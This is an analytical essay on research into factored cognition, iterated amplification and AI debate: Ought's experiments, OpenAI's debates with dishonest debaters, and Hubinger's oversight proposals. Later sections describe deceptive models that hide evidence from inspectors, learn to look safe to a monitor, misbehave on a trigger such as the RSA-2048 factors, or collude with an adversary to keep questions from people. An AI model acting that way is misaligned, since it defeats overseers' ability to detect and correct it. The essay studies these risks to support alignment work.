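Ought, founded by former Stanford researcher Andreas Stuhlmüller, spent much of its first year of experiments building the software to run them. Between March and July 2018, its contractors wrote Mosaic, a web app for making trees of questions and answers, and Patchwork, a command-line program meant to work out the principles for a better Mosaic. By July, Ought had run only informal tests with one person at a time. It said it should already have tried groups, with a human manager handing out the questions. It also thought it had perhaps built Mosaic too soon, because it would have to rewrite large parts of the app.

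Using a human manager also turned out to be a bad idea, because keeping track of who should work on which question was harder than expected. Group experiments had to wait until Mosaic could assign the work automatically. Late that year, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. Most of the questions were reading comprehension exercises from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

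A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up. The groups therefore finished only a few, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. The 90-second limit also made people frantic, which seemed to make the problems harder than necessary. Ought decided to limit how much text each person could read and write, and to bring in "oracles," people with full background information who answered the easy subquestions directly so that everyone else could work on the doubtful ones. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard," but expected that it hadn't yet reached the hard part.

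### A relay of programmers

Alongside Mosaic, Ben Goldhaber ran a looser experiment called Relay from September to November 2018. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

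The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them, and solved four.

This result is weaker evidence against the relay than it seems, because 48 hours spread over 40 problems averages only 72 minutes each, within the range that a single person would have needed. Only 25 of the problems reached more than five people. Ten-minute turns were probably less efficient than ordinary work, as Goldhaber and his coauthor Owain Evans concluded, but most problems got too little time for the experiment to measure the difference.

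The longest chain went through 41 people, who made substantial progress over nearly seven hours of work. But one line of their code set the first digit of a number wrongly, and that line was still there when the last player finished. To find the error, someone had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes wasn't enough. A player in other chains recalled opening ten pages of notes that took the whole turn to read, but made good progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Thirteen attempts at another puzzle produced an answer that was off by about one in the eighth decimal place, which Project Euler counts as unsolved.

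Ought gave several reasons for not drawing a conclusion about factored cognition. Some volunteers couldn't have solved these puzzles alone, so a failure might have had nothing to do with splitting the work. Newcomers needed several attempts to learn that the group would do better if they prepared the next person's turn instead of trying to get as far as possible in their own ten minutes. Players also couldn't tell whether a stranger's code was sound. Goldhaber later said the experiment hadn't been particularly informative, since the problems, the teams or the software could each explain the result.

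If half of the programmers had served as a control group, working alone on the same puzzles for the same total time, Ought could at least have separated the effect of hard puzzles from the effect of bad teamwork. But Relay was exploratory, and Ought was still learning how to run experiments.

### Checking answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers by splitting questions up to having them check answers that way. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. It also suits a world in which expert systems already produce good answers and the problem is knowing when to trust them. Ought also switched because it had found that producing answers to "tasks of any interesting complexity" took extremely large trees of sub-questions, and therefore a lot of human time.

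In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question about a music review from the website Pitchfork while reading at most 650 characters of text. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask them up to six questions. For each question, a new judge played the same game to decide which of the two replies to believe. Both experts could quote the review, and neither could lie about a quotation.

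These trees also grew. In one extreme case, players asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought couldn't tell whether a strategy worked if the trees built with it were never finished.

So it changed the rules to a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and concede everything else. A path from the root to the bottom of the six-level tree needs seven people, while the full tree needs 19,531, so an affordable experiment can reach any depth. But this version only works if the experts know which path to take, and nobody had yet tested how often they do.

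Ought had also hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning once they had rules and feedback, but the players mostly found tricks suited to the game and to music reviews. The staff concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, would have to spend concentrated time designing strategies, and that the work should start again with one-level trees.

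### Forty-nine arguments about films

The resulting experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, was much more controlled. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Whether or not the claim was true, the expert then argued for it with subclaims supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

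At least four people estimated how likely each step was to hold, seeing that step without the others. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

There were 51 arguments, and 49 of them had enough judgments on every step for the main analysis. In all, Ought collected 2,722 judgments on three versions of each argument. Depth 0 was the bare claim, depth 1 added quotations, and depth 2 put subclaims between the quotations and the claim. (The counts for the two shallower versions cover all 51.)

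| Depth | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Accuracy increased with depth, as factored cognition predicts, but this is weak evidence. With 49 arguments, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy of 0.69 is about 13 percentage points, so the difference between depths 1 and 2 could easily be due to chance. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

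Ought also chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. It had to decide which judgment should represent a step (the lowest, the middle one, or something between) and how high that judgment had to be for the step to pass. The figures in the table come from the settings that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. At depth 2, the chosen rule took almost the lowest judgment and rejected the step if that judgment was below 23%, so one very skeptical judge could get a claim rejected. When Ought instead used the middle judgment and required 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55, the same as for judges who had seen no evidence.

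The results were this fragile because the judges disagreed so much. Given the same step and the same quotations, some judges thought the step was almost certainly valid and others thought it almost certainly wasn't. On average they leaned toward believing the claims they read, even false ones, and averaging the opinions of a large panel would not have removed that bias.

Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted, and in eight of them the judges hadn't noticed that necessary evidence was missing. One argument claimed that a film was about high-school activists. It quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids" and "brats," but the reviewer meant immature adults. Details scattered through the review made this clear, but the second expert couldn't fit them into a 200-character rebuttal. Hugh's copies could have overlooked the missing patients in the drug trial in the same way.

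Twelve true claims failed, eight of them because the experts had made mistakes in building the argument and six, with some overlap, because the evidence was too indirect for a small argument tree. For example, a critic can spend a paragraph on a heroine's bad day, with traffic, a racist in a nursing home and a stranger who gives away the plot of her book, and leave readers with a good opinion of the film that no single sentence conveys.

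Ought reported other flaws in the experiment. Its own employees wrote the claims and built the arguments, and they picked claims that suited a two-level tree. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, though Ought excluded those who said this had influenced them. Judges of the main claim also had more text to read at depth 2 than at depth 1, which should have favored depth 2, but depth 2 still did only barely better.

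### Debates about icebergs

Meanwhile, a team at OpenAI was working on debate, the original form of the single-path idea. Beth Barnes, one of its researchers, later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is "pretty closely related" to iterated amplification. In both, people judge small parts of an argument that is too big for them to judge as a whole. Debate saves their time by having two opponents choose which part to judge.

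In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described experiments from the second half of 2019 in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse nearly everyone. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one by any means that worked.

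The team first planned to show transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and test whether a debate helped them more than a single explanation did. These workers rushed, and the team then brought in very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters. The results were still unreliable. The team then gave up on statistical comparisons and set a much higher target. Judges had to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, in at most ten minutes, and the participants had to feel that lying was a losing strategy.

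This was a good decision for a team with little human time available. Detecting a small improvement takes hundreds of judgments, but a handful can show that a debate format fails against an obvious trick. The team could find the trick, change the rules, and play again.

The first trick dishonest debaters used was to evade awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or replying with questions of their own. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round, both sides made a few short claims and objected to the other side's, and the next round was entirely about one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim in the last round.

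Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the tub would overflow only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, and it doesn't. The debater switched between these two meanings of "the iceberg", using whichever one the opponent wasn't attacking. The opponent had only 250 characters to explain the switch to a judge who was new to the subject.

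The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack. If it settles on one meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If different copies give different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Machines are easy to copy, but the human players had to go back and replay a debate from the earlier point whenever an answer seemed to have changed. This required a lot of good faith from the player assigned to be dishonest.

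### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a trick they couldn't fix, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a false step. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false step is.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had managed to factor. The honest debater says that it is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers, and cites a test that shows this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and therefore none at all. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are. The honest debater can only reply that the argument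 contains a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a careful judge, since finding factors is plainly harder than running the test. The physics arguments worried them more because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, checks that it sounds like something an honest person would say, and then defends it the same way with further subclaims.

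Honest arguments can look just as bad. In two that the team wrote out, less than half of the tree had about 30 nodes. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step at the bottom, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

Suppose the tree of 19,531 steps has one false step at a random place. If the honest debater knows where it is, the judge checks seven steps. If neither debater knows, the judge has to check about 18,550 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. Debate was supposed to make huge arguments practical to judge, but in these cases it saves the judge very little work.

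The proofs in favor of debate assume arbitrarily strong debaters, who can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could still pick out the decisive part of an argument too large to write down, but they now considered this overly optimistic. A judge can trust an argument if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. They expected the same limit to apply to iterated amplification, and suggested moving to methods that rely on what a model has learned from data without verifying each step. They thought that theory or machine learning experiments would be better than human experiments for investigating these methods.

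The evidence consists of worked examples without a success rate, and the debaters were people. A model might be better at recognizing its own obfuscated arguments than a physics contractor is. Theorists have since designed a debate protocol that they believe avoids the problem if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the steps. Even so, these debates changed a proposal more than any of the tree experiments did, at a small fraction of the cost of one deep tree. Unlike a good result in a small tree, a dishonest strategy that works in a short debate will probably carry over to a long one, which has more places to hide the flaw.

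### Whether companies had already run the experiment

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody should have needed Ought's experiments. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and noted that people have centuries of experience with finite ones. In his view, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that people are bad at dividing intellectual work. He argued that a business owner who knows contract law will usually end up with a better contract than one who hires a lawyer, because the owner can't fully explain what they want and the lawyer doesn't know what to ask. He added that this problem persists even though there has always been money to be made by solving it. Wentworth presented his argument as a deliberately uncharitable rant, and he credited Ought for running the test.

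Wentworth argued that good intentions don't prevent bad selection, in response to the objection that real bureaucrats play politics and copies of Hugh wouldn't. Most bureaucrats, Wentworth said, are decent people who are trying to help. Somebody deep in the tree might ignore their question and send up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a stirring argument attached. If the message is persuasive enough, each person above passes it on. A large tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that people feel most compelled to repeat, whether or not they are true.

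Wei Dai often criticized HCH, but he thought Wentworth was overconfident. He objected that economists attribute most of the inefficiency of organizations to their members wanting different things. Without that assumption, the standard models can't explain why large firms exist. Copies of one person want the same thing and their labor is unlimited, so evidence from ordinary firms might not apply to them.

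Wentworth drew on his time at startups of about twenty people, where coordination was difficult even though hardly anyone was trying to take credit for others' work. People didn't know whose contribution had mattered or how much a request would burden someone else. Another commenter supported this with a story from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates shared goals and trusted each other completely, but they lacked information they needed about one another, so they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They finally put a price on each unit of infection risk and let everyone decide for themselves.

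Rohin Shah made a different objection, that an organization of people has to train every new member, while a system made of copies can work out an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this but said that if so much depends on it, it should be at the center of the proposals, and somebody should be testing it on people now. Shah also said that enormous trees might work differently. Wentworth was not persuaded, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and one could defend any failing idea by saying it might work at a far larger size.

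Shah and Wentworth agreed about Relay more than one might expect. Before anyone had played it, Shah predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take more than fifty times as long as it would take him alone. He also guessed that a 45-minute puzzle might end with the fifth player ignoring the notes and solving it. A participant told Wentworth that this was more or less what usually happened, though on one of the solved puzzles three players clearly built on each other's code. Wentworth thought Relay's results confirmed what companies had already shown. Shah had expected ten minutes per player to be too short, and thought half an hour each would have gone considerably better.

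Wentworth is right that failures at work are easily gathered evidence, and they do count against the idea that people who share a goal will divide a problem well without practice. They are much weaker evidence about people who have practiced one procedure for months. Ought's experience also suggests that practice together matters. Its sessions went badly partly because participants had no agreed norms, and it learned early on that it wanted a persistent team. Nobody published the experiment that would have separated Wentworth's view from Shah's, in which a small, stable group uses one fixed procedure on new problems while the time per person gradually increases.

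### What the money could buy

Ought wasn't short of money for a small research group. In 2018, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, gave it $525,000. Together with a grant from Christiano, this was meant to pay for up to three new staff and last one to three years, depending on how fast Ought hired. That July, Ought said it wasn't actively seeking donations and was "primarily talent-constrained." It had considered 117 potential hires but hadn't filled any of its open full-time roles. By the end of the year, Ought had received another $225,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

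Larger sums followed. Open Philanthropy gave Ought $1 million over two years in November 2019, and Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists another $1,593,333 in January 2020. The next month, Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in donations, including both grants and $900,000 from Christiano.

At $25 an hour, $3.8 million buys 152,000 hours, or about 47 answers from the six-level tree, with nothing left for staff or software. Deep trees were therefore too expensive for any plausible donor to fund.

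Better small experiments were affordable despite the cost of human time. Even if every judgment in the film study took ten minutes, all 2,722 cost about $11,300. A study ten times as large, with the rules for combining judgments fixed in advance, would have cost about $113,000, or 3% of what Ought had just raised, plus the experts' time. That would have been enough to find out whether depth 2 beats depth 1.

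People were also willing to take part. In 2019 more than sixty participants together worked over 150 hours a week, which cost less than $200,000 a year out of a budget of roughly $1 million. When Christiano advertised for more participants, Ought got more applications than it could handle and took the advertisement down. Time was a bigger constraint, since the six-level tree would still have taken about five months at 150 hours a week.

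Design was the main limit on experiments of the size Ought could afford. After two years, it had no instructions that reliably led judges to the right answer in a two-level tree about a one-page review, and paying for a third level would mostly have added disagreement. Working out such instructions needed a few skilled people with a lot of time, and Ought had spent much of its time on hiring and on four successive pieces of software.

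Ought had planned to fix the flaws in the film study and then try deeper trees and longer texts. Evans announced the study's results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The post received one comment, much later, from Wei Dai, who had looked for a newer report, found none, and asked what had happened. Ought had moved on to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models.

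## Training procedures that were left unspecified

Training was the only practical way to reach a deep tree. But to start a training run, an engineer needs data, a model, a loss, a schedule, instructions for the people involved, and a test of success. HCH's definition contains none of these, even though HCH is easy to specify very precisely, as Christiano noted when he listed its merits.

The equation Amp(M) = M defines a fixed point but doesn't specify a procedure for finding it. Two procedures can have the same fixed point even though only one of them reaches it. For example, the square root of 2 is the positive number x for which x = 2/x. Starting with 1 and repeatedly applying the right-hand side gives 2, then 1, then 2 again, forever. Averaging x with 2/x at each step instead gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places.

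Suppose an engineer wants to train a model on questions like the one about the drug trial. Before the first run, they have to settle at least the following:

- Who plays Hugh, and what instructions does he get? A cardiologist and a statistics student would split the question differently, and both need to know how much smaller a subquestion has to be.
- Which questions does the model practice on? If it never sees one about patients who left a trial, it will probably answer badly when Hugh asks.
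- How do people record their subquestions? They could write all three at once, or wait for each answer before writing the next.
- When does a new model replace the old one as Hugh's assistant? It could happen after every small update, or only once the new model has stopped improving.
- How does anyone measure whether the model copied Hugh correctly? "The evidence is weak" and "the trial gives weak support" are different strings of text with nearly the same meaning.
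- What counts as catastrophic behavior, and who looks for it?

### A complete setup for toy problems

In their 2018 experiment, Christiano and colleagues settled all of these questions except the last, for five puzzles. In each puzzle, the model X gets a large set of facts, such as the links in a network, and must answer questions about them. A short hand-written algorithm, the splitter, replaces Hugh. It can look up single facts itself, and it passes everything else to X.

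| Task | What X has to find | How the splitter divides the question (simplified) | Calls to the splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of a rule that shuffles 64 items | Find where half of the applications lead, then apply the other half from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
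| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1?? | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, then add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to, among 64 points | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

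To find where the shuffling rule σ sends item x after 13 applications, written σ<sup>13</sup>(x), the splitter first queries X for σ<sup>6</sup>(x) and gets an answer y. It then queries X for σ<sup>6</sup>(y), gets z, and looks up where σ sends z. X learned to answer questions about σ<sup>6</sup> in the same way, from cases where the splitter had queried it about σ<sup>3</sup> twice. The splitter can work out σ<sup>3</sup> using lookups alone.

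Four processes run at the same time during training:

1. The software draws a question, and the splitter answers it with X's help. The software records every subquestion, every reply and the final answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, learns from these records which subquestions the splitter asks and how it combines the replies.
3. The software draws more questions and has the predictor answer them with X's help, in place of the splitter. It stores each question with the resulting answer.
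4. X learns to give those answers in a single step.

If a person did the splitting, they would have to work only in the first process, because the predictor could then produce as many training examples as X needed.

The team also had to make many smaller decisions. The version of X that helps the predictor is a running average over about 1,000 batches of training, which seemed to make the process more stable. The puzzles start at size 8 and grow toward 64, increasing a step whenever X reproduces at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The splitter replies with a question mark when the answers from X contradict each other or are inconclusive, and the team excluded those replies from the 85% calculation because they are easy to predict. The rule for increasing puzzle size compares X only with its teacher, so it needs no answer key but can't reveal when the teacher is wrong.

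For comparison, the team trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. The directly trained models needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed the thousands of calls in the table. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because the predictor and X had to compute each answer before X could learn it.

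If people did the work at Ought's rate of $25 an hour, taking ten minutes per call or answer, 24,000 calls would cost $100,000, while ten million correct answers would cost almost $42 million. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls than the puzzles did, since a person is much harder to predict than a short algorithm, but they still expected splitting a task to be easier to learn than solving it.

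They also tracked accuracy at each depth. X always did a little worse than the system it was copying. That system did slightly worse at each depth than X did one level shallower, because it needed several right answers from X at once. At any time, about half the puzzles were of the largest size reached so far and the rest were mostly smaller, so X could keep correcting its mistakes on easy questions while it learned harder ones.

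The experiment is good evidence that the training loop can work when the splitting works, even though the target keeps moving and X never sees a correct answer to a hard question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it settled little else. An algorithm did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can split real tasks. The puzzles had known answers, which made progress easy to measure, but amplification is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. X learned by copying answers, whereas the team suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward from the amplified system and training X to maximize it.

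Another, less obvious simplification was in the choice of training questions. To answer questions about σ<sup>13</sup>, X has to train on σ<sup>6</sup> and σ<sup>3</sup> too, and the team could choose the training questions so that every subquestion came up often enough. Nobody can list in advance all the subquestions that people will ask about drug trials. Christiano and colleagues left the designer of a realistic system to build a suitable collection of questions.

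### Three projects in need of a researcher

The following summer, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) wrote in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that this was still the only paper that had implemented the method, though they pointed to a close relative, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, which improves by learning to imitate its own slower search. They proposed three further projects, and added that they weren't working on any but would be interested in collaborating.

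One project was to train a model on high-school mathematics. To find the slope of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2, a person could split the problem into writing f as 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiating to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and substituting x = 1 to get 9. A public dataset had plenty of similar problems. An ordinary model already solved 76% of those that resembled its training problems and 50% of those that went beyond them, for instance with larger numbers. Researchers hoped that splitting would help most with the problems that went beyond the training set.

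Researchers still had to decide how to split the problems. A program had generated the dataset, and running it in reverse might produce the pieces, but Evans and colleagues didn't know whether those pieces would suit amplification. Experts could write the splits instead, but their usual way of solving such problems probably wouldn't give the most useful ones. Researchers would first have to find out what to ask for and then train the experts to produce it.

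Another project was to train on step-by-step records of running computer programs. It left open which programs to use, which basic operations to build in, and whether to aim for perfect answers or for good answers on much larger inputs. The remaining project would let a model choose between a quick answer in one step and a slower one that takes several calls to the model, perhaps based on its confidence in the quick answer.

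Evans and colleagues explained the method with an example that nobody had implemented, in which a network learns to multiply. It starts with one-digit products, multiplication by 10, and demonstrations of how to split larger products. To find 384 × 19, it adds 300 × 19 to 84 × 19, splitting each of those again until it reaches products it can already compute, and gets 5,700 + 1,596 = 7,296. Distillation then has to train the network to answer 384 × 19 in a single step.

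A small network of a standard kind can't learn to do this for large numbers, even from correct answers. Amplification makes the task harder because the network learns from its own answers, some of which are wrong. A different network wouldn't remove the problem, since there is no general way to compress an exponentially large tree of steps into one step. AlphaZero's network plays well without having compressed perfect play, which shows that an imperfect copy can still be very useful. But anyone who trusts a model because HCH is trustworthy needs to know how much the model differs from HCH.

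Small copying errors also build up from round to round, much as wrong answers do in a deep tree, so the engineer has to decide how accurate a copy must be before the next round starts.

Experimenters also need to tell whether errors come from how the problem was split or from distillation, which trains a model to copy the resulting answers in a single step. In the multiplication example every split is correct, but someone who saw only the final model's wrong answers might blame the splitting. Evans and colleagues suggested comparing the model's single-step answers with its answers when it splits the problem, and with those of a model trained on correct answers. If only the single-step answers are poor, the errors come from distillation.

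The announcement *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* warned that the project descriptions "leave many choices undetermined," and that anyone who took one on would first have to choose an objective, a dataset and a model. One reader asked for a follow-up about anyone who tried a project or decided against it, and another reader agreed, but nobody reported back in that discussion.

### Safety checks without the tools

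Even a complete version of this loop would have covered only part of the proposal, which also needed a procedure to catch a model that might copy its teacher's answers throughout training while pursuing some other goal.

Hubinger described two such procedures in his comparison of eleven proposals. One is intermittent oversight, in which a person inspects the new model, with the model's own help, each time the target of imitation changes. The person uses transparency tools, which show what a neural network is computing, and searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. These inspections have to be frequent because a model that has already become deceptive may start hiding the evidence. The overseer is always at least as capable as anything the model has learned to imitate. But the model may become more capable than what it imitates if it finds a more compact way to do the same work, and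 Hubinger thought it had to find one for the method to be competitive.

In relaxed adversarial training, the model learns from the overseer's verdict throughout training. One could write the loss as

imitation error + λ × (the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe),

where λ sets how much the estimate matters. Somebody has to choose λ, and a model under strong pressure to lower the estimate may learn to look safe without being safe. Hubinger described this danger as overfitting to the oversight signal.

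He had worked out this method at length in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which explains why testing behavior isn't enough. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n occasions in training and then faces m occasions in use. If someone starts out thinking that every failure rate is equally likely, they should put the chance of at least one failure in use at

m/(n + m + 1).

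After a million occasions in training without a failure, there is a 50% chance of a failure during the next million. Even this estimate assumes that the occasions in use are just like those in training. A deceptive model would look for a difference between them, such as the date.

A model might behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the obfuscated arguments. Nobody could write that input during training, but somebody may publish the factors later. Relaxed adversarial training deals with such cases by letting the adversary describe an input without producing it. The overseer then estimates how likely the model is to meet such an input and how likely it is to misbehave if it does. If the estimates are 2% and 50%, the input adds a 1% chance of failure, which training tries to reduce.

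Since the overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody has, the second estimate has to come from inspecting the model's internals. Hubinger wrote that the overseer would want to know what the model believes about the world, what most affects its decisions, how it would act in situations that nobody can construct, and what goal it is pursuing, if any. He thought the method would mostly work, with a few caveats, if someone could make models transparent enough, but gave it little chance otherwise.

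The hardest requirement was that the overseer could be convinced that at least one competitive model was safe. An overseer that distrusts everything it can't understand will reject dangerous models, but if it can't understand any capable model, it will reject all of them and training will never finish. The tools to prevent this did not exist in 2019, and Hubinger expected that they would probably require major advances in understanding how networks represent the world.

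The definition of catastrophe was also left open. Hubinger worked with a broader idea, "acceptable" behavior, which allows honest mistakes and doing nothing interesting. He suggested it might include never deceiving people, or never choosing an answer for its later consequences, but he didn't settle on a test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later chose a much narrower substitute that people could check by reading. It trained a model to continue stories without anyone getting injured.

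### Two attempts to fill in the details

Hubinger had also tried to write down the training loop for people and open-ended questions. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019), a person gets a question and either answers it or writes two subquestions. Another trained model, the adversary, predicts how well the main model would answer each one. The main model answers the subquestion it is likely to get right, and people handle the other, splitting it further if needed. A person then combines the two answers or asks another pair of questions. The main model learns from the human answers, and the adversary learns from how far off the main model was.

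If Hugh asked whether the two groups in the drug trial started out alike and whether missing patients could have changed the result, people might need to work only on the question about missing patients. In a binary tree of 127 nodes, they could follow a single path of seven nodes. As the main model improved, it would answer more of the questions on that path, whenever the adversary was confident enough in it. A good adversary could later direct an inspector to the parts of an argument most likely to contain a mistake.

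Hubinger's procedure is much closer to a training setup than the definition of HCH is, since it specifies who answers which questions and which errors each model learns from. It still doesn't specify the model's size, the amount of data, the confidence level at which the model takes over, the instructions people receive, or a test of success. Hubinger made clear that it was not a proposal for building a safe advanced AI. For instance, if the model and its adversary both developed goals of their own, they might cooperate to keep people from ever seeing certain questions, and he didn't know how to prevent this.

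The post included no experiment and very little explanation of its equations. Rohin Shah liked the idea but found the mathematics hard to read. He also thought one procedure could replace the separate steps for amplification, distillation and iteration. Hubinger partly agreed, but he kept distillation as a separate step because it gives the model extra practice without using more human time. He said he hadn't had time to write more and had chosen to publish the post as it was rather than not at all. Shah replied that a post is probably not worth publishing if it takes up more of its readers' time than the author would have needed to explain it.

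In 2021, Hubinger began asking anyone who proposed a way to train safe AI for a "training story." A training story describes what kind of algorithm the finished model should run and explains why training would produce that algorithm rather than another with the same scores. The following year, a participant in a research training program applied this idea to several proposals in *a distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories*, which Hubinger had not checked.

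The exercise soon exposed gaps in the training procedure for imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. A model can't process all of its own weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so several copies would have to inspect different parts and share summaries, perhaps in a tree like HCH. The safety check for one training step would then depend on the same kind of coordination that the training was supposed to produce. The participant couldn't say which network design would work, and considered the lack of good enough transparency tools the main limit. For two of the other proposals, reinforcement learning with transparency tools and STEM AI, it was unclear even what kind of model the training was meant to produce.

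### Yudkowsky's objection to the free variables

In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the scheme's missing details. He saw many free variables, and he suspected that Christiano answered each objection by setting one of them in a way that made another problem worse. He couldn't find any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work, though he acknowledged that he might be misunderstanding it.

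One of these variables is how long each person works. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano. But nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a person a month, so Christiano's scheme gave each person about a day. Yudkowsky doubted that people with a day each could do the hard work. Giving people more time makes the tree more capable but raises the cost. At Ought's wage, 10,000 examples cost about $42,000 at ten minutes each, $2 million at a working day each, and $40 million at a working month of 160 hours each.

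Another unspecified detail is how exact the imitation of people has to be. Yudkowsky doubted that rough copies of trustworthy people would stay trustworthy. But he also argued that a machine able to make exact copies would already be extremely powerful, so developers would first need a way to control it.

Yudkowsky also questioned a plan Christiano had mentioned earlier, in which developers train a million different predictors and test them against real people wherever they disagree. This would make the system about a million times slower. He estimated, without much confidence, that exposing a single dishonest predictor could take 14 million samples, each requiring a day of someone's thinking. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number would be enough. With so little of the procedure settled, their estimates of the resources it would require differed by a factor of perhaps a million.

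Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal. He had since lost faith in the plan with many predictors and now preferred to verify and inspect a single model. He accepted rough copies as long as training had removed any tendency to work toward harmful ends, though amplification would have to make up for the lost ability.

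Christiano's answer is more consistent than Yudkowsky gave him credit for, but it depends on two methods that nobody had. Overseers would need a way to understand why a model chose an action, and developers would need a way to ensure that the model never failed badly, even on rare inputs. Christiano called both problems hard and said that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his own approach was doomed.

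### Whether the details could wait

Christiano replied to the broader complaint that nobody was claiming to have solved alignment, and that the main question was which directions were most promising. In a later discussion, he said he would be comfortable with a lot of tinkering to get his methods working, as long as the work didn't grow in proportion to the cost of the AI project and people could do it while AI systems were still scaling up.

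There was some justification for leaving the details unspecified. Details become outdated quickly, and a team that had settled them all for GPT-2 in 2019 would have designed its procedure for a model that could barely split a question into smaller ones. An argument about where perfect training would lead doesn't depend on which networks are available. The 2018 team could choose its running average and its 85% rule by experiment, so nobody needed to debate them beforehand.

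The discussion also covered GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow, who invented them, says he had the first one working on the night he thought of it. An idea can therefore go from conversation to experiment without years of specification, but Goodfellow's already included what each network should learn, real images were easy to get, and anyone could judge the results by looking at them. Someone who wanted to train a model toward HCH on economic policy questions had no comparable way to see whether it was working.

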